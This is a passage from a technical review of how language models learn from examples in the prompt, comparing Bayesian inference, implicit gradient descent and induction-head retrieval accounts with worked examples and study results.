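Tong and colleagues tested the effect of ambiguity by asking models to name a sport for a given country. With eight demonstrations, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 60.2% when the demonstrations pointed clearly to one rule and 20.2% when they fitted several. On a second task, naming a person associated with a company, the scores were 84.5% and 64.8%. The Bayesian view predicts lower scores with ambiguous demonstrations, but the size of the gap is harder to interpret because some of those demonstrations may have favoured the wrong rule, such as naming a country's most popular sport.

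### A scaling law from Bayes' rule

If demonstrations are evidence, Bayes' rule should predict the shape of the curve as their number grows. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive that shape in three steps:

1. Let task m have prior ρₘ, and let Pₘ be the probability it gives to a demonstration. Assume that every demonstration in the prompt is equally probable under a given task.
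2. After n demonstrations, the probability of the whole set under task m is Pₘ multiplied by itself n times. The posterior of task m is therefore proportional to ρₘPₘⁿ.
3. Average Pₘ over the tasks, weighted by their posteriors, to get the probability of the next correct answer:

P(next answer) = Σ ρₘPₘⁿ⁺¹ / Σ ρₘPₘⁿ

Suppose a prompt could come from either of two tasks. The right task gives each demonstrated answer a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, but the right task has a prior probability of only 0.01. With no demonstrations, the correct answer has a probability of 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108. Demonstrations change this probability as follows.

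| Shots | Log-odds of the right task | Posterior of the right task | Probability of the next answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1 | −2.4 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 3 | +2.0 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 4 | +4.2 | 0.985 | 0.89 |

Every demonstration adds the same evidence, ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2 nats, so the log-odds rise linearly. The probability in the last column rises slowly at first, jumps between one and three shots, and then levels off just below 0.9, its maximum under the right task. Steady updating can therefore produce a sudden jump in probability. The prior mostly determines when the jump happens. If the right task were a hundred times rarer, with a prior of 0.0001, the jump would come only about two demonstrations later, since ln 100 is 4.6 nats.

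Real demonstrations vary in how much they reveal, so Arora and colleagues multiply n by a fitted number K, which they call the efficiency of in-context learning. Each demonstration still adds a constant amount of evidence, but with K = 0.5, reaching the posteriors in the table above would take twice as many shots.

### How well the law fits

Arora and colleagues trained their own small models on GINC and compared four curves. In the power law, the negative log-likelihood falls as a power of n. The bounded power law and the logistic curve also level off at low n. The error is the typical gap between predicted and actual probabilities, divided by the average probability.

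| Curve | Error when fitted to all points | Error when extrapolating from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |

When fitted to all the points, the four curves do almost equally well, with the Bayesian one slightly behind. But the Bayesian curve is the best at predicting the remaining 95% of the points from the first 5%, which is a harder and more useful test.

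That advantage depends on a simplifying assumption as well as on Bayes' rule. To reduce the number of fitted values, this version of the law assumes that each task assigns one probability to its own demonstrations and a second probability to those of all other tasks. A version that grouped the values differently had an extrapolation error of 0.0603, hardly better than the power law. A version with no grouping had an error of 0.182, the worst of all.

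The Bayesian law's parameters also have interpretable meanings, and researchers can check whether the fitted values make sense on GINC because they know how its data was generated. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as expected for five equally common concepts. K generally rose with the length of the demonstrations, as expected if longer demonstrations carry more evidence.

The results on real language models are less favourable to the Bayesian law. Across seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average error was 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with how these models behave, but do not claim to have proved it, because curves with no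 Bayesian basis fit about as well.

They also left out the last tenth of each context window, because many models got worse there. The law couldn't have fitted that decline, because when every demonstration is correct, its predicted probability can level off but never fall. It can describe the rise and the plateau, but the declines need another explanation.

Demonstrations can also bring back behaviour that post-training (later training that shapes how a model responds to users) made unlikely. According to the fits, this happens because post-training lowered the prior probability of a task that the model can still do.

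### Steering and shots in one equation

In Bayes' rule, the prior and the evidence enter as separate terms of a sum. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use this to predict what happens when an experimenter changes both the prompt and the model's internal activations. Their model of a concept's log-odds against its opposite is

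log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of shots and m is the strength of steering. The other four letters are numbers fitted to the data. The probability of an answer that matches the concept is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

The term b is the prior log-odds, before any demonstrations or steering.

The term γN^(1−α) represents the evidence from N demonstrations. Every demonstration matches the concept and contradicts its opposite, so plain Bayesian updating would make the evidence proportional to N. Earlier measurements had found slower growth, with the negative log-likelihood falling as a power of the number of demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues therefore multiply N by a discount proportional to N^(−α), following *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025). There is no discount when α = 0, and when α = 0.5, doubling the evidence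 takes four times as many demonstrations.

The term a·m comes from assuming that the log-odds depend linearly on how much of the concept's direction the residual stream vector contains. Adding m units of that direction then raises the log-odds by a·m. Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change of prior because this term, like the prior, doesn't depend on the prompt.

Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the log-odds without steering are √N − 4. In the last column, steering adds 1 nat to the log-odds.

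| Shots | Log-odds | Probability | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 9 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 25 | +1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 64 | +4 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The concept overtakes its opposite when the log-odds reach zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

Without steering, the crossover comes at 4² = 16 shots. Steering that adds 1 to b moves it to 3² = 9 shots, and steering that subtracts 1 moves it to 5² = 25. The discount makes these shifts larger for less probable concepts. If b were −8, adding 1 would move the crossover from 64 shots to 49.

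The discount is the weakest part of the derivation because the final formula doesn't match the assumption behind it. The derivation assumes that the negative log-likelihood falls as a power of N, so for α = 0.5 its excess over some floor halves each time N quadruples. In the example, the formula instead gives a fall from 0.018 at 64 shots to about 0.000006 at 256. Since neither Bayes' rule nor the power law implies the final formula, the discount is best judged by how well it fits.

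### Testing the equation

Bigelow and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model whether it would say a given statement, and every demonstration gave the yes-or-no answer that matched a particular persona. They chose five personas that the model was unlikely to adopt unprompted. The matching answer was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the rest, so a general preference for either word couldn't account for the results.

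To find a steering direction, the researchers subtracted the model's average activation on one set of contrasting examples from its average on the other. They added the direction at layer 12, where it had the most effect. For each persona, they tested every combination of 25 shot counts from 0 to 128 and 29 steering strengths, averaging the model's probabilities over 100 random sequences of demonstrations. They fitted the four numbers to the resulting 725 averages. They then repeated the fit ten times, each time leaving out a few neighbouring steering strengths and predicting the results for them.

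The correlation between these predictions and the model's actual probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five personas. For the crossover points it was 0.97. Other models and tasks gave similar results:

| Model and task | Correlation on held-out data |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, same personas | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B, same personas | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, personas | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, personas with a higher prior | 0.87 |
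| Llama-3.1-8B, relabelled sentiment | 0.96 |

In the relabelled task, the demonstrations were financial sentences labelled positive, neutral or negative, with the three labels swapped. Llama-3.1-8B needed many more shots to adopt the new labels than to adopt a persona. Llama-3.1-70B needed only a few shots to adopt the personas. The equation can fit this result with a higher prior or with stronger evidence per shot, but does not predict it.

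These correlations are high for four fitted numbers. They are good evidence that shots and steering combine roughly by addition in log-odds, but weaker evidence about the shape of the curve. The held-out data differed from the fitted data in steering strength, so a prediction for 128 shots could use other results at 128 shots. Forecasting many-shot behaviour from a few shots, as Arora and colleagues did on GINC, is a separate test. Correlation also doesn't penalise predictions that are consistently too high or too low.

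Bigelow and colleagues note that their equation fits averages better than raw data. Averaging can hide abrupt flips on individual prompts, so a good fit to the averages doesn't show that the model's log-odds rise smoothly on any single prompt. The equation also depends only on the number of demonstrations, not their order.

Steering follows the equation only within a certain range. At large strengths the probability drifts towards 0.5, even with many demonstrations, whereas the equation predicts that it will move towards zero or one. In some models, including Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that these models may represent the concept non-linearly or not at all, or that their method may have failed to find the right direction.

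The equation also handles only concepts with two alternatives. The relabelled sentiment task has three labels, but it still compares only two ways of labelling. Several of the same researchers have since studied richer cases. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model rate a story for six emotions after each sentence, and found that the ratings moved along smooth paths in a space of few dimensions. They did not fit a law for how evidence accumulates, because evidence in free text varies enormously from one passage to another.

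### Instructions as priors

A written instruction also provides information about the task. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) treats the instruction as a prior and measures its value by the number of extra demonstrations that would reduce the error by the same amount.

The test case is a linear function with five unknown coefficients. When the prompt contains no demonstrations, a very precise task description that is always right is worth about 106 demonstrations to an ideal Bayesian predictor. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the description belongs to a different task, its value drops to 4.7 demonstrations, because nothing in the prompt indicates whether it applies. After 100 demonstrations, which provide evidence of whether it applies, the same unreliable description is worth another 83.5.

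Small Transformers trained on such problems came close to the ideal, but pretrained language models did not when they had to answer directly. Every model that Nguyen and colleagues tested this way made far too little use of very precise descriptions, even though the prompt stated how precise they were. Most came close to the ideal once they could reason before answering. The errors in the direct answers count against any claim that a language model weighs prior and evidence correctly in a single step.

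The Bayesian view also implies that instructions should matter less as demonstrations accumulate. Tong and colleagues prove that, for an ideal predictor, the influence of an instruction shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations, even if the instruction is wrong. They tested this on Qwen3-235B with addition problems written with a multiplication sign instead of a plus sign. The model's output became less sensitive to the sign as the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 50. When the wrong sign varied between demonstrations, the output became more sensitive to it. The proof doesn't cover that case, in which each demonstration adds a new misleading instruction as well as evidence.

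### Tasks the model has never seen

The strict view does not easily explain how a model can do tasks that are new to it, such as labelling good experiences "foo" and bad ones "bar". A defender can reply that the model learned a broader task in pretraining, such as sorting sentences by sentiment and naming the groups with whatever words the prompt supplies. That is plausible, but a defender could say something similar about any task a model turns out to be able to do. Unless someone specifies the prior in advance, the view risks explaining every result after the fact.

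Experiments with small models show how much Bayesian predictions depend on the prior. Wurgaft and colleagues trained Transformers on sequences of coloured balls drawn from a fixed set of urns, and on two other kinds of problem. They compared the models with two Bayesian predictors, one whose prior covered only the urns in the training data and one whose prior covered every urn that the same process could have produced. Both predictors follow Bayes' rule, but they give different answers about a new urn. Training on more varied urns made the models behave less like the first predictor and more like the second. With a moderate variety of urns, longer training moved them back towards the first.

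Panwar and colleagues likewise found that models trained on a wide enough variety of tasks could handle new tasks, departing from the Bayesian predictor for their training data. Models trained on GINC, which has only five concepts, failed on new concepts.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* that Bayesian accounts describe inference once the relevant alternatives are available to the model. These accounts do not explain how a model comes to consider a kind of rule outside its current set. A stricter test of the Bayesian view has to fix the prior beforehand, as coin-flip experiments can, or check a property that Bayesian predictions should have under any prior, such as the martingale property.

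## The learning view: the model fits a function to the demonstrations

In the learning view, the demonstrations are training data for a much smaller model that exists only in the activations for that prompt. The forward pass runs a learning algorithm that fits this small model to the demonstrations. This view can therefore explain how a language model handles tasks that are new to it, which is difficult for the strict Bayesian view.

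The clearest evidence comes from regression, where inputs and outputs are numbers and researchers can compare the model's predictions with those of standard algorithms.

### Learning a linear function from the prompt

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a Transformer with 9.5 million parameters from scratch on prompts made of numbers. Each prompt had its own linear function, which multiplied each of 20 inputs by its own weight and added the results. The weights were random, so the model had to infer them from the demonstrations.

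Twenty noiseless demonstrations are just enough to determine 20 unknown weights, so the error of least squares, the standard method for this problem, drops to zero at that point. The Transformer's error stayed close to that of least squares at every prompt length. It was 0.02 with 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of about 1.

Memorisation can't explain this. The model was trained on 32 million functions, but answering each test prompt with the best match among them would have given an error of about 0.2. A model trained on only 10,000 functions did about as well, although the best match among those would have given an error of about 0.5. The model must therefore compute something from the demonstrations that works for functions outside its training data.

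### One attention layer as one gradient step

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one attention layer can have the same effect as one such step, provided that it leaves out the softmax. Researchers call this simplified version linear attention. The derivation has three steps:

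1. Let the current function be Wx, and let the prompt contain N demonstrations (xᵢ, yᵢ). The loss is half the average squared error, L = (1/2N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)².
2. One gradient step with learning rate η changes the weights by ΔW = (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − Wxᵢ)xᵢᵀ.
3. The prediction for a query x therefore changes by ΔW·x = (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − Wxᵢ)(xᵢ·x).

The last expression has the form of linear attention. Each demonstration's input xᵢ is a key, its current error yᵢ − Wxᵢ is the corresponding value, and the input x is the query vector. The head multiplies each value by the dot product of its key and the query vector, then adds up the results, and the layer's output matrix multiplies the sum by η/N. The layer therefore changes the prediction exactly as the gradient step would, without computing ΔW.

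For example, the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) both fit y = 2x, so the right answer for the query 3 is 6. The weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.2, which makes η/N equal to 0.1.

- **By gradient descent:** the errors are 2 and 4, so the weight rises by 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1.0. The prediction becomes 1.0 × 3 = 3.0.
- **By attention:** the dot products with the query are 3 and 6, so the prediction rises by 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3.0.

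The layer also updates the demonstrations' positions, replacing the outputs 2 and 4 with the remaining errors, 1 and 2. A second layer can then repeat the calculation on these errors. It adds 0.1 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 1.5 and brings the prediction to 4.5.

| Layers | Implied weight | Prediction | Distance from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 5.25 | 0.75 |

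### More layers and more demonstrations

In this table, the number of layers varies while the number of demonstrations stays at two. Extra layers take further steps on the same data, which brings the prediction closer to that of the function that best fits the demonstrations.

Extra demonstrations change the data, but in this example they would add no information, because one noiseless demonstration already determines the single weight. If the prompt listed both demonstrations twice, the average in step 2 would be the same, and one gradient step would still predict 3.0. With 20 unknown weights or noisy outputs, more demonstrations supply information that extra layers cannot replace.

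A trained model has a fixed number of layers, so in this construction it takes the same number of steps with four demonstrations as with four hundred. More demonstrations improve its predictions because they determine the function better. This would explain saturation, since further demonstrations add little once the function is determined.

### What trained models compute

To see whether training produces the weights in the construction, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten inputs and ten demonstrations. Its predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step, and its weights matched the construction after a correction for scale. It also failed in the same way as the gradient step when the inputs were larger than those in training. Together, these matches are strong evidence that the layer performs a gradient step.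 *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a theoretical reason for this result by proving that a single layer of this kind can do no better.

Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour fitted a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for the curvature of the loss. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) makes a similar argument. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained Transformers use a second-order method instead of gradient descent, relying on curvature as well as slope.

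The construction also assumes that each input shares a token with its output, but in most prompts they are separate. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them, a two-layer model appeared to use its first layer to copy inputs and outputs into shared positions and its second to take a gradient step. The model matched one step of gradient descent instead of two, so the number of layers doesn't directly give the number of steps.

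*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared trained Transformers with several textbook methods. It used problems with eight inputs and too few demonstrations to determine the function, because the methods give different answers in that case.

| Layers | Closest method |
|---|---|
| 1 | One step of gradient descent, though the fit is poor |
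| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the demonstrations' outputs, the model's predictions most closely matched ridge regression with the penalty that Bayes' rule implies. In this setting, fitting a function and updating a belief give the same predictions, so the two views differ only over how the model computes them.

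Probes gave some evidence about how the model computes its predictions. Akyürek and colleagues could decode the sum of each input times its output from around layer 7 and the fitted weights from around layer 12, which is the order in which a regression algorithm would compute them. But non-linear probes did better than linear ones, which suggests that the model stores these quantities differently from how the hand-built constructions do.

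### From regression to language models

All these models were trained only on regression problems. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) reports that pretrained language models can also do regression from examples in the prompt, but says it is debated whether they use gradient descent.

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the analogy to two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. If a head leaves out the softmax, its output splits into a part from the query's own text and a part from the demonstrations:

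output = W₀q + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) = (W₀ + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q

Here q is the query vector, the k's and v's are the keys and values of the demonstration tokens, and W₀ summarises the query's own text. The demonstrations act like a change to W₀, and gradient descent on a linear layer produces a change of the same form, with error signals in place of the values. Dai and colleagues therefore call the values "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, meaning further training on the demonstrations.

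Dai's analogy is looser than von Oswald's construction, in which the values were prediction errors, so adding them up reduced a loss. Dai's rearrangement works for any linear attention layer, regardless of its values, so the case for implicit fine-tuning depends on experiments.

Dai and colleagues fine-tuned each model's key and value matrices on up to 32 demonstrations, using each demonstration once, in the same order as in the prompt. Fine-tuning corrected some of the answers that the models had got wrong without demonstrations. In-context learning also corrected 86% of these in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. The two methods changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and random changes score about 0.

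A high overlap in correct answers is unsurprising when in-context learning gets most queries right anyway. On one set of film reviews, in-context learning in the smaller model got 92.7% of all queries right and 91.8% of the fine-tuned model's corrections. A version with five labels is more informative, because in-context learning got 45.0% of all queries right but 66.7% of the corrections.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, re-examined the internal similarities in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found two problems. Dai and colleagues had rescaled the attention outputs before comparing them, which can give two large, unrelated changes a similarity of 0.25. Without the rescaling, the average similarity fell from 0.187 to 0.102. Untrained models, which can't learn in context, also scored about as high as trained ones on this measure.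 On another measure, based on attention weights, the trained model scored higher than the fully untrained model on three of five datasets.

Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that fine-tuning adjusts early layers using error signals from later ones, but in a forward pass information only moves up through the layers. They tried a form of gradient descent that updates each layer from that layer's own prediction. This raised the average similarity from 0.102 to 0.167, which is still low.

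### Objections and replies

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) distinguishes between the claim that some set of Transformer weights makes in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent and the claim that language models acquire such weights from ordinary text. The regression studies support the first claim, but the paper makes three main objections to treating them as evidence for the second.

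Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but language models are sensitive to the order of demonstrations. One possible explanation is that the algorithm takes the examples one at a time, as a construction by Akyürek and colleagues does. But when Shen and colleagues tested this with LLaMA-7B and eight demonstrations, in-context learning was still significantly more sensitive to order than two step-by-step forms of gradient descent. This is a difficulty for the learning view, but also for explanations based on Bayes' rule, because the product of probabilities in the rule doesn't depend on order either.

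**Unrealistic weights.** At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero in von Oswald's construction, but the matrices in real models are much less sparse. However, von Oswald and colleagues point out that only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, and dense matrices can have the same product as sparse ones.

The factor η/N is harder to justify, because it has to change with the number of demonstrations. In the worked example, a layer with the factor fixed at 0.1 would predict 6.0 if the prompt listed both demonstrations twice, and 9.0 if it listed them three times. Softmax would prevent this by making the attention weights sum to one, but the layer would then no longer compute the exact gradient step.

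**Mismatch with fine-tuning.** Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight demonstrations and compared its ten most probable next tokens with those from in-context learning. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two orderings of the same prompt. Fine-tuning also needed far more data, reaching 42% accuracy on news topics with eight examples and 69% with 512.

A defender can reply that the construction trains a small model inside the activations, so its results needn't resemble those of fine-tuning the whole language model. Shen and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by also fine-tuning a single matrix in one layer, and the gap remained. They couldn't test every part of the network that might act as the smaller model.

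These objections and the results of Deutch and colleagues make it unlikely that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning. They don't rule out that some layers of a language model fit a simple function to internal features of the demonstrations. That weaker claim is hard to test until someone specifies the function and the features.

### Context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved an exact result that requires neither linear attention nor a regression task. In a Transformer layer, the attention output goes into an MLP, which first multiplies it by a matrix W. Let a be the attention output at the query when the prompt has no demonstrations, and a′ the output when it has them. Removing the demonstrations and adding the following change to W leaves the MLP's output the same:

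ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a confirms this. Since aᵀa equals ‖a‖², the result is W(a′ − a), so (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. With single numbers, if W = 3, a = 2 and a′ = 5, then ΔW = 4.5, and both (3 + 4.5) × 2 and 3 × 5 equal 15.

The change has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single vector, and it is the smallest change to W that gives this match. The formula above omits the connection that carries the attention output around the MLP. When that connection is included, the demonstrations also change a bias vector. Dherin and colleagues checked the full version on a ten-layer Transformer trained on regression, and the outputs agreed to about a millionth. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the designs of Llama and Gemma.

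The identity is exact, but it doesn't show that the model has learned anything useful. It holds for any a and a′, as long as a isn't zero. An irrelevant paragraph produces a ΔW, and so do demonstrations that make the model less accurate. Dherin and colleagues note that the identity holds even for a model with untrained weights.

The change also depends on the query. If another query had a = 1 and a′ = 4, ΔW would be 9 instead of 4.5. Fine-tuning produces one set of weights for every query, whereas this change must be recomputed for every token.

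Dherin and colleagues also show that adding context tokens one by one changes W through updates that have the form of gradient descent. As they acknowledge, any series of additions to W can be written this way. For each addition G, one can define a loss whose gradient is −G divided by the learning rate, so that a gradient step adds exactly G. Because this loss is defined from the change itself, reducing it needn't make the answers more accurate.

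Evidence of useful learning must come from a separate measure, such as error on new queries. Dherin and colleagues provide such evidence for regression. With linear attention and suitable weights, the implicit change becomes a gradient step on squared error. In a trained Transformer, the implicit changes reduced test error much as actual fine-tuning did, and pointed in similar directions to the fine-tuning changes. They also found that a single fixed ΔW could approximate a given context's effect on new queries, and that fitting it to more queries improved the approximation. They did not run these tests on language. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), which broadens the theory, also leaves models trained on language to future work.

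### Tests on pretrained language models

The idea that each layer takes one gradient step is still debated, according to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) extends the analogy to prompts that contain earlier outputs and their scores. It shows that attention can combine these much as a reinforcement-learning algorithm would, but the match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

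Other studies look for signs of gradient descent in a model's behaviour. In gradient descent on squared error, a larger error produces a larger update. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) reports that Zhou and colleagues looked for this pattern in 2025 using structural priming, the tendency to repeat a recent sentence structure. If a verb appears in a structure it rarely takes, the prediction error is larger, so the priming should be stronger. They found this effect in language models and argued that errors drive in-context learning. The result fits gradient descent, but surprising evidence can also produce larger shifts under Bayes' rule.

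Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, compared how much the same data helps a model when it is in the context and when it is in the weights. They used fine-tuning to show that GPT-2's predictions from context fell at least 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token short of the best possible. Most of the shortfall they identified came from general expectations about the output, which fine-tuning corrected but the context did not. This is further evidence that in-context learning and fine-tuning aren't interchangeable, though it doesn't show which algorithm the forward pass runs.

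Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared three language models with two simple classifiers that used the same demonstrations. They chose logistic regression to represent gradient descent. The other classifier, nearest-neighbour, gives a query the most common label among the most similar demonstrations. On two sets of news articles, the language models and the classifiers had similar accuracy and mostly gave the same answers. On film reviews, with ten demonstrations, the language models scored 90 to 93% and the classifiers 72 to 73%, probably because the language models could also use what they had learned about sentiment in training.

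Overall, the language models agreed slightly more with the nearest-neighbour classifier than with logistic regression. Narnoli and Surdeanu take this as evidence that attention works more like a comparison with similar examples than like gradient descent. But every prompt contained only the query's nearest neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour classifier chose the most common label in the prompt. A language model with majority-label bias would agree with it even if it never compared the query with the demonstrations.

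## The retrieval view: the model looks up labels in the prompt

In the retrieval view, a language model works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier. Its attention heads find the demonstrations that match the query and copy their labels, which requires no gradient steps and no prior over tasks. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues identified heads in small models that look for a match and copy what came after it, and named them induction heads.

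### Induction heads

Suppose that "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a story and "Mrs" appears again later. If each word is one token, two heads in different layers can complete the name:

1. At every position, a previous-token head copies in information about the token just before. The position of "Dursley" then carries a record that "Mrs" came before it.
2. At the second "Mrs", the query vector of an induction head matches the keys of positions that carry this record. The head attends to "Dursley" and copies it, which raises the logit of "Dursley" as the next token.

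Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. They identified the heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model can't have memorised. They defined in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is broader than following demonstrations.

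This advantage grew abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models showed neither change, as expected if the mechanism needs two layers. When the researchers altered the architecture so that each key could include the previous token, one-layer models improved as well. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models the evidence was only correlational, because the researchers did not ablate them.

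Even in small models, copying doesn't depend on induction heads alone. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the top induction head reduced copying in small open models, but removing the MLP in the same layer reduced it at least as much. In Pythia-70M, the copying score changed by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP.

Literal copying also can't label a sentence that hasn't appeared before, so the match has to depend on meaning. Olsson and colleagues found an attention head in a 40-layer model that could match this way. They gave the model lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on the numbers of earlier lines in the same category. The same head also copied random sequences,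 so a single head can match both exact tokens and categories.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can do a smoothed form of counting. If "Dursley" has followed "Mrs" three times and "Potter" once, exact counting gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. When its attention is less sharply focused, the circuit also gives some weight to partial matches and to how common each word is overall.

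### Repetition raises probability

*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much repetition alone changes a prediction. Repeating the sentence "Answer is A" in a prompt to LLaMA-7B raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Sentences made of random tokens also became highly probable after enough repetitions.

Repetition can make a token more likely even when the rest of the sentence changes. Yan and colleagues kept two tokens fixed and replaced the rest with new random tokens at each repetition. The probability of the second fixed token rose from about 0 to 0.4 when it came right after the first, and to about 0.2 when other tokens separated the two, however far apart they were. The effect was stronger in larger models. Yan and colleagues trace it to patterns in ordinary text. In Wikipedia, they found, the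 more often a word has appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again.

In a prompt with demonstrations, the model picks up the answer format through the same tendency. On a multiple-choice exam, masking the questions and option text in the demonstrations left LLaMA-65B just as likely to answer with one of the letters A to D, but replacing the option letters and the word "Answer:" made it much less likely to do so. Picking up the format may explain some of the large gains from a first demonstration.

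Repetition also produces majority-label bias. With five balanced demonstrations, the model got 59.5% of the questions with answer D right and 64.4% of the others. When the researchers moved the right option to D in all five demonstrations, which kept them correct, accuracy rose to 77.2% on the D questions and fell to 58.1% on the others. Liu's prompts, which used one label throughout, are a more extreme case.

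A rising probability doesn't show which components caused it. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compared repetition that follows natural text with repetition that demonstrations induce, and concluded that several mechanisms cause repetition. Attention heads contributed differently to the first and later repetitions. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing induction heads damaged pattern-following more than removing "repetition neurons" did, and that removing both damaged it most.

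If the labels "foo" and "bar" appear equally often, repetition makes both more probable but favors neither. To choose between them, the model has to connect each label with the sentence before it.

### Label tokens collect information

A label comes after its sentence, so attention can carry information from the sentence to the label's position. *Label Words are Anchors* tested whether this happens in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Blocking label tokens from attending to earlier text in the first five layers changed many of the models' answers, while doing the same in the last five had almost no effect. In later layers, the attention from the final position to each label predicted the model's answer with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance.

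Another test discarded the demonstrations and kept only the internal vectors at the labels and at formatting words such as "Sentiment:". Accuracy fell from 56.8% to 55.6% for GPT-J and from 51.9% to 45.0% for GPT2-XL. When vectors from randomly chosen words replaced those from the labels, GPT-J's accuracy fell to 31.5%, although the best of 20 random choices reached 52.3%.

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, extended this work to Llama 3 and Falcon models with up to 70 billion parameters. They found that information about a sentence first gathers at the token just before the label, such as a colon. Attention heads then copy it to the label token, whether the label is right or wrong. Finally, heads at the end of the prompt attend to labels whose sentences resemble the query and copy those labels.

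To test the last step, Cho and colleagues cut the attention from the end of the prompt to the labels in Llama 3 8B. With four demonstrations, accuracy fell by 10.2 points from 68.6%, while cutting random connections had almost no effect. Removing the demonstrations would have lowered it by 17.9 points. The model therefore kept more than 40% of the demonstrations' benefit without direct access to their labels. Cho and colleagues suggest that some of this remaining benefit comes through the colons of earlier demonstrations, where the model has already predicted a label for each sentence.

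They also found that more than half of the heads attending to labels did not favour the correct ones. These heads copy a mixture of all the labels in the prompt, which pushes the answer towards the most common label.

### A circuit that stores and retrieves labels

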